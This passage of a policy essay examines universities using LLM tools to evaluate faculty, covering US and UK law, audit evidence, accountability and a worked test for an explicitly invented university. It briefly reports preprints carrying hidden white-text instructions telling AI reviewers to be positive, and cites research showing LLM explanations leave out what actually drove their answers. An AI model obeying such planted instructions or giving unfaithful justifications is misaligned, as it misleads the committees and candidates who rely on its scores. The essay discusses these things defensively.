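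A separate 2026 bill by Senator Sabrina Cervantes would bar California State University from replacing faculty with generative AI. CalMatters reported that no lawmaker had opposed the bill, that it had nearly cleared the legislature, and that Cal State had taken no position. It was not among the four workplace AI laws that Xinhua reported Newsom had signed on September 30, so a Cal State campus should check its final status before relying on it. The bill was mainly meant to protect teaching jobs, and it is unclear whether an AI tool that took over reading colleagues' research, which is also faculty work, would count as replacing faculty. Until the law is clearer, the Sacramento State settlement, which requires talks with the union before a bot evaluates faculty, offers that campus more direct protection.

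#### Illinois

An amendment to the Illinois Human Rights Act, effective January 1, 2026, makes it a civil rights violation for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect. The covered decisions include promotion, renewal, discipline, discharge and "tenure", so the Illinois law fits faculty evaluation better than California's new law does. Employers must also tell employees that they use AI for these purposes.

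The Act's definition of an employer includes the state's public bodies, so the Act covers public universities. The duty to give notice does not depend on how strongly the AI influences the result. A department that uses an LLM to rank promotion files as background should therefore assume that it has to tell the candidates, even if the committee reads every file.

#### Colorado

Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in 2024 but replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to software that "materially influences" certain important decisions, including those about jobs and pay. The software's output has to be more than a trivial factor in the decision and affect the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

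Under this definition, a merit raise based partly on AI rankings would probably be covered. A tool that only organizes or summarizes information for a human reader is exempt unless it also produces an inference that materially influences the decision. A vendor might therefore present its product as a summarizer, but software that ends each summary with "strong case" or "weak case" is classifying candidates.

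A covered employer must give notice before it uses the tool, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against the employee, the employer must give her a plain description of the tool's role within 30 days. She can ask for correction of inaccurate personal data and, "to the extent commercially reasonable", for a human review. The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to change the decision, consider the primary evidence, and not simply default to the software's output. These requirements for human review are stricter than those in many universities' own policies.

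The right to correction does not cover opinions, predictions, scores or protected evaluations. A professor can demand that her employer correct the record if a tool credits her with eight articles instead of twelve. If the tool counts all twelve but rates them mediocre, she would have to use the human review to challenge that rating.

The Act has no express exemption for universities, and it includes special procedures for student records, which suggests that legislators expected it to cover some of them. It is less clear whether the Act covers public universities, because it takes its definitions of "employee" and "employer" from a state wage law that does not apply to state bodies. But it also protects any individual whose access to an opportunity in Colorado is evaluated by someone doing business there. Littler, a law firm that represents employers, reads the Act as excluding applicants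 and employees who do not live in Colorado.

Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties. Until 2030, he generally has to give violators 60 days to fix a problem if it can be fixed. His rules on the explanations that employers owe are due by January 1, 2027, the day the Act takes effect (Colorado General Assembly, *Automated Decision-Making Technology*, 2026). A lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay the start (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). A professor can't sue under the Act itself, but she can still bring a discrimination claim under existing law (Venable, *Colorado's New AI Law*, 2026).

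### Why the vendor does not take over the university's duty

*Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, shows that a vendor could be liable if its tool discriminates, but that liability would be in addition to the university's.

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He claimed that employers using Workday's screening software had rejected him for more than 100 jobs, sometimes within hours and in the middle of the night. Workday answered that it was not his employer and that its customers made the hiring decisions.

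In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed discrimination claims against Workday to continue on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. Discrimination laws cover an employer's agents, and the plaintiff, Derek Mobley, had alleged that employers let Workday reject applicants, which is traditionally the employer's job. Lin distinguished this from supplying a spreadsheet or email program that an employer uses to sort people by its own criteria. She dismissed the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated intentionally. In May 2025, she let the age discrimination claim proceed on behalf of applicants over 40 nationwide.

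These rulings concern whether the claims may proceed, not whether Workday's software discriminated. They also concern hiring by many employers. Still, a tool that marks promotion candidates "below standard" resembles what Mobley described more than a system that stores their dossiers does.

An employer is still responsible for discrimination when a court finds that its vendor acted as its agent. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *Arizona Governing Committee v. Norris* (1983). Arizona let its employees choose retirement plans from private insurers, all of which paid women smaller monthly pensions than men. The state argued that it had only offered what was available on the market. The Court held the state responsible because an employer can't offer discriminatory terms through another company.

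The result is similar under British law, which requires public bodies to consider how their policies affect equality. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police over its use of facial recognition. The force had never properly checked whether the software was biased by race or sex, and the manufacturer would not release details of its training data. The Court accepted that the manufacturer might have commercial reasons for secrecy but held that the police still had to meet their own duty. Most British universities have the same equality duty, so one that bought a tool with a secret scoring formula would have trouble showing that it had complied.

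A university can ask a vendor to indemnify it, which means paying its losses if someone sues. The university would still be the defendant, and the vendor could keep its promise only if it had the money. From 2027, Colorado will void contract clauses that make one side pay for the other's own discriminatory use of automated decisions. Courts there will divide fault between the tool's developer and the organization using it. But the developer is not liable under that part of the Colorado law if the university used the tool in a way the developer had not intended, marketed or agreed to. A college that bought software to match reviewers with articles and then used it to rank professors for raises could be left with the whole liability.

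### AI detection in misconduct cases

A case against a professor can also start when AI software flags text or images that look fabricated. In the US, the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) oversees misconduct investigations into research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Universities that receive this funding must follow its regulations.

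On August 14, 2026, ORI published guidance on generative AI. Mondaq (2026) reports that, under the guidance, AI detection should not be the sole basis for a finding of misconduct. A detector can give investigators a lead, but they have to examine the full record and determine whether the researcher did the work as reported. The investigation committee needs scientific expertise, and ORI suggests it may also benefit from an AI expert.

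The guidance did not change the legal standard. The university still has to prove that the researcher more likely than not departed significantly from accepted practice and did so intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. A detector's output is not direct evidence of intent. If software flags a paragraph as AI-written and the professor admits she used an LLM to polish her English, the university has confirmed the detector's result but has not shown misconduct.

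Even an invented reference may not legally be fabrication, because the regulations define fabrication in terms of data or results. It could be fabrication in a literature review, where the references are the data. If a tool counts false references, a person would need to judge which kind each one is.

ORI does not set a minimum accuracy for detectors or specify which AI records a university must keep. An accused professor may need her prompts and drafts to show how she used an LLM, while the university needs the detector's output and version number. These records can disappear quickly from commercial services, so the university should secure them as soon as an allegation arises.

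The guidance covers research misconduct and does not apply directly to an ordinary promotion review. If a committee lowers a candidate's rating because a detector flagged her article, but never accuses her of misconduct, it might therefore avoid the misconduct rules. She would suffer some of the same harm as under a formal charge, without the notice, burden of proof or expert investigation.

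## Disclosure of methods and responsibility for the result

Many of these laws require a university to tell faculty that it uses a tool, but a university can often comply with a notice that would not help anyone find a mistake in a score. Useful disclosure gives people information they can act on. A professor checking her own record, a committee deciding how far to trust a score, and an auditor testing the tool each need different information.

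### What each audience needs

A professor needs to know before her review begins that the university will use an AI tool to evaluate her work. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two models for notifying employees. From October 2027, Connecticut will require employers to give the tool's name and purpose, the kinds of personal data it analyzes, where the data come from, and a contact. Draft rules in Illinois would require a notice every year, and another within 30 days of adopting a new or substantially updated tool. Illinois postponed its hearing on those rules in June 2026.

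To find mistakes in her evaluation, a professor needs more than a general description of the tool. She also needs a list of every document it read about her and a copy of what it produced. The list may be more useful, because she will immediately notice a missing book or an article by someone with the same name. She should get both before the committee votes, while an email is still enough to correct an error.

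A faculty member under review also needs to know how much the tool's output counted. She learns almost nothing from "one factor among many", and a percentage would be accurate only if the committee used a formula. The university can instead describe how the committee used the score, for example that members saw it after recording their own ratings, or that nobody gave a second reading to articles scoring below 2.5.

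Finally, the faculty member being evaluated needs the name of the person who can correct the inputs, the body that hears appeals, and the deadline. Teleki and colleagues use the term "public legibility" for whether people can find, understand and use such procedures with the time and access they have. An appeal procedure described only on a page for administrators is not publicly legible in this sense.

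The committee needs to know how often the tool is wrong and on what kinds of work, which a single accuracy figure does not show. A useful disclosure would be: "In a test on 200 journal articles from our science departments, the tool placed 12 of the 50 best articles in the bottom half. We have not tested it on books or on work in other languages." A committee that reads this before a historian's case knows to set the score aside. If the university has not tested the tool itself, it should tell the committee so and include any figure from the vendor.

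To repeat the test, an auditor needs the exact model version, the instructions, the scoring criteria, the settings, the number of runs and how the university combined them, the test results, and a dated list of changes. The university can publish much of this, but not individual scores or personnel files, so it should publish results for groups and let the auditor see the underlying records in confidence.

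### Why the model's name is not enough

Suppose a professor learns only that a certain version of ChatGPT gave her article 2.4 on a four-point scale. She submits the article to the same version, asks for a score and gets 3.1. She can't tell whether the university made a mistake, because its tool might have read only her abstract or followed stricter instructions.

The university then gives her the instructions, the settings and the file that the tool read. The file stops at page 9 of 24 because the conversion to plain text failed. She runs the instructions thirty times on that file and gets an average score of 2.4, then thirty times on the complete article and gets an average of 3.0. She has shown that the university's score came from an incomplete text and that the missing pages affected the score, though the higher score is not necessarily right.

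The university can rerun a disputed score only while the vendor still offers the version of the model that produced it. The university should therefore keep the file and the output, and rerun the score promptly.

### Trade secrets

Vendors have good reason to keep their methods secret. Many build their products on another company's LLM, so their instructions to the model may be most of what they own, and a competitor could copy them in an afternoon. But a professor needs those instructions to check her score.

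Even if the vendor keeps its code and instructions confidential, the university can show a faculty member the inputs and output of her evaluation, the criteria, and the results of the university's own tests. It can let an auditor read the instructions under a confidentiality agreement. It can also require the vendor to rerun a score with one input changed, which needs no access to the code. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission's case against iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, began with such a check, when a rejected applicant reapplied with a more recent birth date and got an interview.

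That case settled for $365,000. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies it as an employment dispute in which the claimant's side had full access to the evidence. The paper also lists Uber and Lyft drivers who challenged their deactivation without such access and got no remedy. Arbitration agreements also hindered the drivers, so the comparison does not prove that they failed because of secrecy.

If a vendor refuses even confidential testing, the university should not use the product for personnel decisions. The experience of Houston's teachers shows the risk of relying on a secret formula that nobody can check. The university could also face legal consequences. New Jersey's civil rights agency has warned that employers can be liable for a tool even if they do not understand how it works, according to Mondaq's *New Jersey Takes The Lead On AI Accountability In The Workplace*.

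### Gaming

Faculty who know the tool's criteria may write to satisfy them. This is harmless when the criteria are good. A scholar who describes her sample more fully because the tool checks for it has improved her article. It becomes a problem when the tool is flawed. If a university announces that its tool gives higher scores to long sentences, faculty will write longer sentences.

Secrecy hides an exploitable flaw in the tool only until someone discovers it, and then whoever has time to experiment gains an advantage. The university should publish the criteria and fix or report the flaws. It can withhold the articles it uses for testing, since a vendor could tune its product to them, and it could wait until the end of a review cycle to release the tool's exact instructions.

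In July 2025 Nikkei reported finding preprints in which authors had hidden instructions for AI reviewers to be positive, some in white text on a white page. Knowing the university's instructions to its tool might make this trick slightly more effective, but it works without them. Removing hidden text from files before scoring is a better defense than keeping the university's instructions secret.

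### Confidential letters

If a tool reads outside letters, its summary may reveal who wrote them. A phrase such as "one reviewer, who edited the candidate's first book" identifies the writer to the candidate. The university could tell the candidate that the tool read five letters and have a colleague remove identifying details from the summary, much as UNH has a colleague summarize evaluations for candidates.

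Keeping the letters out of the tool would be simpler. The university could then show the candidate everything the tool read and produced, and reading five letters would not be a great burden for the committee.

### Models that nobody can fully explain

Even the company that trained an LLM can't trace exactly why it gave one article a 2 and another a 3. Asking the model for its reasons does not solve this. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave LLMs example questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, even when it was wrong, and their explanations did not mention the pattern. An LLM's written justification for a score may likewise leave out what produced the score.

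A university can still disclose how the tool behaves, including its error rates by field and how much scores change when someone shortens the abstract or removes the word "novel". But Tennison (2026), in *Update from the GDS Responsible AI Advisory Panel*, wrote that British public bodies find LLM outputs hard to test, especially without a collection of good and bad answers for comparison. Most universities lack such a collection for faculty work.

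A university that owes a candidate reasons should take them from people who have read the work. Committee members don't fully understand their own judgments either, as defenders of the tools can point out, but they can answer questions and change their minds when a candidate shows that they misread a chapter.

### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

The best evidence on whether disclosure rules work comes from New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023. An employer that uses a covered tool for hiring or promotion must get an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, or how often it scores them above the median. The law sets no minimum result, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law.

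The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions, so a New York university that gave an AI score the same weight as outside letters and a committee's reading could decide that the law did not apply.

In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023, spending up to 30 minutes on each. They found bias audits from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. Only 11 employers had posted both.

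From these figures, an outsider can count the employers that complied but can't tell whether the other 95% broke the law, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance." Some employers used no covered tool, and others may have sent notices directly to applicants. If 40 of the 391 employers had covered tools, the 18 audits would represent 45% compliance. If 200 did, it would be 9%. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city, so the law did change some behavior.

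Only nine of the 386 ratios between groups in the published audits fell below the four-fifths mark. That is suspiciously few, because auditors interviewed for a related study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below it for some group. Several of these auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. An employer's lawyers might reasonably prefer paying the city's fine, at most $1,500 a day for each violation, to publishing evidence that someone could use to sue.

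For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits. Of these audits, 53% had at least one ratio below four-fifths. None concerned a tool used only for promotion, so the evidence applies to faculty evaluation only by analogy.

Even published audits often lacked the information needed to check them. Of these audits, 86% omitted the date when the employer first used the tool. Some auditors used artificial data, and one generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Employers also replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address. Without version numbers, Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether a change in results between years came from the tool or the applicants.

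Missing data could also change the result. In 83% of audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Suppose a tool advances 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, for a ratio of 0.90, and 20 more people did not give their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 45/120 and the ratio would fall to 0.75. If all 20 advanced, the ratio would rise to 1.08. Neither extreme is likely, but a university that publishes only the 0.90 leaves out this uncertainty.

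Combining data from several employers or jobs, which the city allows, can hide a problem completely. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticizes the city's guidance for ignoring the difference between combined results and those for each position. The same thing could happen with two colleges at one university:

| | Women advanced | Men advanced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| College A | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 1.00 |
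| College B | 8 of 20 | 16 of 20 | 0.50 |
| Combined | 88 of 120 | 96 of 120 | 0.92 |

A reader who saw only the last row would have no reason to look at College B. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, add that the rules don't specify whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole decision. The two kinds of audit could give opposite results at a university, since a committee can correct a tool's bias or make it worse.

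The city's enforcement was also weak. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the responsible agency. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the agency had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the auditors found at least 17 potential problems among the same companies. The city's hotline also misrouted 75% of the auditors' test calls, so the small number of complaints was poor evidence that employers were complying. The agency agreed to most of the recommended changes, and WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) warns companies to expect more aggressive enforcement, including over algorithmic decisions.

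New York's experience suggests that a university should not let each department decide whether its tool needs disclosing. Instead, every promotion file could include a signed statement that lists the tools people used or confirms that they used none. A missing statement would then be easy to notice, and a false one would be misconduct. The university should also keep all its test results in one place, including bad results and those from earlier years.

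### The UK's transparency register

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is a form that government bodies use to describe their algorithmic tools for a public register. It has a short section in plain language and a longer one that covers who owns the tool, how it affects decisions, what data it uses and what could go wrong. The standard doesn't cover universities, but they could copy its format, which lets ordinary readers and specialists read only the section meant for them.

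The government announced in February 2024 that the standard would become mandatory for its departments. That November, The Guardian reported that no department had registered a tool since. A batch of records followed in December, and Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had counted 33 records by January 2025. The National Audit Office had reported in 2024 that 37% of the 87 government bodies it surveyed used AI. Some of their tools would have been exempt, so the two figures can't be used to calculate a compliance rate. The register has grown since, but outsiders still can't tell how many tools are missing from it.

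Registers that depend on self-reporting have had trouble elsewhere too. New York City publishes an annual list of its agencies' algorithmic tools, and the 2026 list was the longest yet. But a later audit found that the city relied on agencies to report what they used, according to City & State (2026). A university could compare its register with purchasing records and software licenses, which would reveal some tools that departments had forgotten or chosen not to mention, but not a chair's personal chatbot account.

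### Many hands and the moral crumple zone

Disclosure can show that a score was wrong without settling who should act on it. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any one of them responsible. He argued for judging people by their own contributions, because blaming whoever is at the top ignores what the others did, and blaming the whole organization holds each member only slightly accountable.

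Software increases the number of people involved in a decision and gives them something else to blame. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that people could use the computer as a scapegoat, while the companies that owned the software disclaimed liability for it. At a university, the vendor can say that it only supplied information, the provost that the committee decided, and the committee that it relied on an approved tool, and all three might be telling the truth.

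Blame can also fall on one person who had little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls that person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she argued that the human operator can protect the technology's reputation in a similar way. One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it was closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close the valve. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

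Iowa's rule that reviewers are responsible for everything in their reviews is fair when a reviewer chooses to use AI and can check its output against the work being reviewed. It would be unfair if a university required her to use a tool, gave her forty summaries in a week and withheld the tool's error rates, because she would be responsible for errors she could neither predict nor detect.

This does not excuse a reviewer who signs an assessment of a book she never opened, because she could have read it or declined the task. Responsibility should depend on whether someone had the information, time and authority to act differently.

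Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that if nobody can predict what a learning machine will do, nobody can fairly be blamed for it. This argument is weaker for evaluation tools because, although nobody can predict which books a tool will misjudge, tests show that such tools misjudge some work. A provost who adopts one accepts those errors on other people's behalf and should plan for them.

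### Dividing the duties

A university can reduce the problem of many hands by assigning duties before anything goes wrong. Each duty should go to whoever can carry it out.

| | Before the tool is used | When a score is disputed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Reports known failures, allows testing, announces model changes | Supplies logs and reruns the score | Control of the software |
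| Procurement office | Writes the vendor's duties into the contract | Enforces the contract and recovers costs | Right to block a purchase |
| Provost | Approves the tool for one stated use and publishes its record | Suspends the tool, reopens cases | Authority over promotion procedures |
| Department chair | Checks that the tests cover the field | Gives the candidate her inputs and output, corrects the file | Right to withdraw a file from the tool |
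| Committee | Decides what the output can be evidence of | Gives reasons that hold up without the score | Freedom to disregard the score |
| Individual reviewer | Reads the work and records a view first | Explains that view and reports anything odd | Time, error rates, protection from penalties |

The procurement office has a narrow role because its staff know contracts, not history or chemistry. A vendor's promise of "95% accuracy" may satisfy a purchasing checklist but mean nothing to a philosophy department, so faculty should judge the test results.

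### One wrong score

Suppose a committee votes four to three against promoting an associate professor of history. In its letter, the committee describes her research as below the level of recent promotions and cites her AI score of 2.3, compared with an average of 2.9 for recent successful candidates. She asks for her inputs and finds that the tool processed only nine pages of her 300-page book and skipped the rest because they were scanned images.

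The committee must explain the decision because it cast the votes, and the chair must explain what was in the file. If the software skipped pages of a professor's work, the vendor must tell the university why, and the professor should not have to write to the vendor herself. If no committee member can say what was wrong with her research apart from the score, the committee probably based its decision on the score.

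The committee may no longer be able to reverse its recommendation, since it has gone to the provost. The provost should send the case back, or ask the president to do so if the president has already ruled. A new panel should read the book without seeing the score, because the original seven members can't forget it.

With a margin of one vote, the score could have changed the outcome by changing one person's vote. If the university argues that the score made no difference, it should have to show that the error was harmless, because it chose the tool and controls the records. The professor could not prove the opposite without knowing what seven people were thinking.

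The university must also repair the harm, whoever caused the error. If the new panel approves her promotion, it should take effect from the original date, with back pay. If the panel turns her down after reading the book, she is not entitled to the promotion, but she has had a proper decision. If this had been a tenure case, the university would need to extend her appointment until the new panel finished, because she could otherwise lose her job before winning. The university should also look for other candidates whose files contained scanned pages, since they may not know that they have anything to appeal.

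How the error happened determines only who is at fault. If the vendor knew about the problem with scanned pages and did not disclose it, the university can seek its costs under the contract. If the vendor's manual contained a warning that the provost's office never passed on, that office is at fault. If the chair saw "9 pages" beside the book and sent the file forward anyway, the chair shares the fault. These inquiries could take a year, and the professor's new review should not wait for them.

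### One named official or shared governance

Making a single official responsible for the tool gives candidates someone to write to with a complaint, and makes it harder for everyone else to pass the complaint along. One official can also act quickly. If a vendor changes its model during promotion season, someone has to be able to stop the tool that day, and a faculty senate that meets monthly can't. The UK's transparency form includes a field for each tool's senior responsible owner, presumably for similar reasons.

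But naming an official can create another moral crumple zone. A university might appoint a director of AI who answers for every score but has no authority over promotions and can't cancel the contract. An official who bought the tool also has a reason to defend it, and no administrator is an expert in every field.

Shared governance lets people who understand the work decide whether a tool can evaluate it, and it gives those who will bear the errors a say in advance. Its weakness is that a collective vote can leave no individual responsible for the result. If a senate of sixty approves a tool and it fails, no senator has to answer the affected candidate's letter, and half may have left office by then. Teleki and colleagues also note that there is little systematic evidence on whether such committees are effective or last.

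An elected faculty body could decide whether the university may use a tool, for which fields and purposes, and on what evidence, and it could withdraw its approval. The provost would then be accountable for how the university runs the tool, including every notice, correction and suspension. The provost is a better choice than a director of AI because the provost can reopen a promotion case. But because the provost's office runs the tool, appeals should go to a faculty panel instead. The panel should be able to see the inputs, the output and the test results, and the president should have to give written reasons for rejecting its findings.

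## A due-diligence procedure worked through for one tool

Once a university knows who would be accountable for a tool, it still has to decide whether the tool is good enough to use. Governments have written procedures for making this decision about their own software. These don't bind universities, but a university can borrow from them.

### The official frameworks

Canadian federal departments must follow the Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last updated in June 2025 according to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*. The government's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the directive covers decisions about federal employees and applies even when an official makes the final decision. Before launching a system, a department must test it for bias and publish an impact assessment. The 2024 text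 also required at least one outside expert to review each system except those with the lowest impact.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a questionnaire that departments complete at the start of design and again before launch. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 75. A system with 95 risk points scores 56%, which is "high impact", the third of four levels. If its safeguards earn at least 60 points, the formula takes 15% off the risk score, lowering it to 48%, or "moderate impact". Departments that don't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score, so a department can lower its risk score by not asking the vendor about its data. A university that copies the questionnaire should treat unknown answers as high risks.

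Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, set the equivalent rules for US federal agencies. This White House memorandum, known as M-25-21, is strictest about "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with significant effects. It presumes that AI used for decisions about federal employees' pay, promotion or performance is high-impact. Before using such a system, an agency must:

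- test it in a way that reflects real conditions
- compare its benefits with those of the existing process, and list its costs
- have someone in the agency who did not develop it review the assessment
- get the signature of the official who accepts the risk

If an agency can't see the vendor's code, even for trade-secret reasons, it must still test the system from outside, for example by submitting queries and checking the answers.

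*Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026) treats AI as a principal basis for a decision if officials approve its output without independently reviewing the record, regardless of the written procedure. This limits an agency's ability to avoid these duties by arguing that a person makes the decision. The guidance mainly aims to increase the use of AI in hiring, but agencies must still check regularly that their low-impact tools work, according to *OPM calls for wider AI adoption in federal hiring process* (Federal News Network, 2026).

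The *AI Risk Management Framework* from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary and divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. NIST is now revising it. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a newer NIST draft that helps organizations design their own tests instead of relying on standard ones.

The Higher Education Community Vendor Assessment Toolkit (HECVAT) is the only one of these frameworks made for universities. It is a security and privacy questionnaire that vendors complete themselves, and recent versions also cover AI. It can help a university decide whether to trust a vendor with confidential files, but it can't show whether a score measures the quality of research.

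None of these frameworks sets a minimum accuracy for a tool that scores publications. Each university has to choose its own.

### Two proposed uses and their alternatives

Larkfield University and all of its results are invented. It has 1,000 faculty members, who each submit two publications for annual review. Of these 2,000 publications, 1,600 are journal articles. Two colleagues rate each publication from 1 to 4, each spending about 45 minutes on it, and the average rating affects the author's raise. A vendor offers Larkfield an LLM tool that scores articles on the same scale.

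The provost's office begins by writing down what the tool would do. It has two proposals:

- **Rating.** The tool's score would replace the second colleague's rating of every article. This would save 1,600 readings, or 1,200 hours a year.
- **Search.** Larkfield gives merit awards for outstanding research, and department chairs nominate the candidates. The tool would list high-scoring articles that no chair had nominated, and the award panel would read them without seeing the scores. A low score could not cost anyone a nomination.

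Each proposal has an alternative that needs no AI. If Larkfield asked each person for one publication instead of two, colleagues would read 1,000 fewer publications and save 1,500 hours, more than the tool would save. Larkfield would judge people on less evidence, although each person could choose their best work. For the awards, Larkfield could invite faculty to nominate themselves, which costs almost nothing but favors confident people.

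### Consulting the faculty

An elected faculty committee publishes both proposals before the university signs anything. It asks each department which kinds of work the tool might misjudge and whether people would prefer to submit one publication.

The answers give the committee things to test. Public health researchers worry that the tool will underrate survey studies, which some LLMs have scored lower than other research. Several people who write in a second language ask whether it gives higher scores to papers with long sentences. Historians point out that most of their best work is in books. The committee excludes books and non-English articles because the vendor has no evidence on either.

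If the committee had rejected both uses, Larkfield could have stopped there and saved the cost of testing. On Canada's questionnaire, a department reports whom it consulted and whether those people raised concerns, but it can report serious concerns and still go ahead.

### Vendor evidence and data handling

The vendor reports a correlation of 0.6 between its scores for 5,000 biomedical articles and the citations they later received. This is real evidence, but it doesn't show that the tool agrees with experts or works for economics. Larkfield asks for results by field, the model version, and the source of any human ratings. NIST has drafted templates for this kind of documentation, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026). The templates could eventually make vendors' answers easier to compare.

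The university also has to know where the files go. The completed HECVAT covers the vendor's own security, but the vendor may send each article to another company's LLM, so Larkfield asks whether that company keeps the text or trains models on it. The library checks whether its licenses allow staff to upload publishers' PDFs.

An LLM may also have been trained on the articles it evaluates. For an article from 2015, the training data may include years of praise, so a good score might reflect only that earlier exposure. Vought advises agencies to check that vendors have not trained their systems on the test data. Larkfield therefore tests the tool on articles published after the model's training data ends and never gives the vendor the experts' scores.

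### Pass marks

The committee sets four pass marks and files them with the date before anyone sees a result:

- In each field, the lower end of the 95% interval for the correlation with experts must be at least 0.3.
- The tool must not score any tested group of articles more than 0.2 points lower, relative to the experts, than other articles.
- Reviewers must correct at least 80% of wrong scores.
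- For the search, the tool's list must contain at least twice as many outstanding articles as a random list of the same length.

Larkfield can use statistics to estimate how often a tool will be wrong, but not to decide how many errors are acceptable. Suppose the tool's scores correlate at 0.5 with the average of two experts' scores, and the experts' scores correlate with each other at 0.5 too. If all the scores follow bell curves, the tool would put about 96 of the 400 best articles in its bottom half. A colleague as reliable as the experts would put about 80 there. Replacing the colleague with the tool would save Larkfield 1,200 hours a year but misplace 16 more of the best articles, or one for every 75 hours saved. A professor who spends her weekends reading for the committee might be more willing to accept that trade than someone who wrote one of the 16 articles.

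The committee also has to decide whether to risk rejecting an acceptable tool or approving a poor one. With 80 articles in a field, a tool whose true correlation is 0.45 would fail the first pass mark about two-thirds of the time, because the sample is too small to rule out a much lower value. A more lenient rule would approve more tools like this one, but also some much worse ones.

### The local test

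The committee draws 200 articles at random, no more than one per author. Ninety come from science and engineering, 80 from social science and 30 from the humanities. Two experts in the field score each article without seeing the author's name, the tool's score or each other's score. The scoring takes 300 hours.

The tool's scores correlate at 0.50 with the experts' average. Another 200 articles would give a somewhat different figure, so the committee calculates a 95% interval. It first converts the correlation *r* to a value *z* whose random error is close to a bell curve:

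z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)] = ½ ln(1.5 / 0.5) = 0.549

The standard error of z depends only on the number of articles, *n*:

1 / √(n − 3) = 1 / √197 = 0.071

The interval for z is 0.549 ± 1.96 × 0.071, or 0.41 to 0.69. Converting these limits back to correlations gives 0.39 to 0.60. With 30 articles, the standard error is 1 / √27 = 0.192, and the same steps give 0.17 to 0.73.

| Field | Articles | Correlation | 95% interval | Pass mark of 0.3 |
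|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science and engineering | 90 | 0.55 | 0.39 to 0.68 | Met |
| Social science | 80 | 0.45 | 0.26 to 0.61 | Missed |
| Humanities | 30 | 0.50 | 0.17 to 0.73 | Missed |
| All fields | 200 | 0.50 | 0.39 to 0.60 | Not applied |

The overall result looks good, but it isn't enough to approve the tool for the humanities. The interval for those fields is so wide that the tool might be nearly useless for philosophers or better for them than for chemists. If the correlation stayed at 0.50, the humanities sample would need about 70 articles to meet the pass mark. The 40 additional articles would take experts another 60 hours.

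The tool narrowly misses the pass mark in social science, and the vendor suggests that 0.26 is close enough. The committee refuses, because a pass mark gives no protection if it can be changed after the results come in. The committee could test more articles, but it should decide how many before it starts. A university that keeps adding articles until a tool passes will eventually approve some bad tools by luck.

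The vendor could also fairly argue from the test that its tool is nearly as accurate as a third expert. The two experts' scores correlate at only 0.5, so a third equally reliable expert would correlate with their average at about 0.58. The tool correlates with it at 0.50. Of the 50 articles that the experts rated highest, the tool puts 12 in its bottom half, while a third expert would probably put about 10 there. If overall accuracy were the only concern, Larkfield would have a reasonable case for replacing the second colleague with the tool.

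### Testing for bias between groups

The committee next compares the tool's scores for 50 survey and interview studies with its scores for the other 150 articles, after adjusting them to have the same average and spread as the experts' scores. Relative to the experts' scores, the tool's scores are 0.30 points lower for the survey and interview studies than for the other articles. The 95% interval is 0.04 to 0.56, so the true gap could be below the limit of 0.2. But the committee had decided to judge the tool by the estimated gap, so the tool fails.

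The experts may be the biased ones, but Larkfield would need a reason to prefer the tool's opinion to theirs.

An editor then rewrites 60 abstracts in shorter sentences without changing their content. The plain versions score 0.12 points lower on average, with an interval of 0.04 to 0.20. Because this test compares each article with itself, 60 articles are enough for a fairly precise estimate, and the committee doesn't need expert scores. Style alone can therefore affect the score, although the effect is below the limit.

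The committee also adds authors' names and employers to 60 anonymous articles, varying the names by gender and the employers by prestige. The average score barely changes. Larkfield still plans to remove names, because a later version of the model might respond to them differently.

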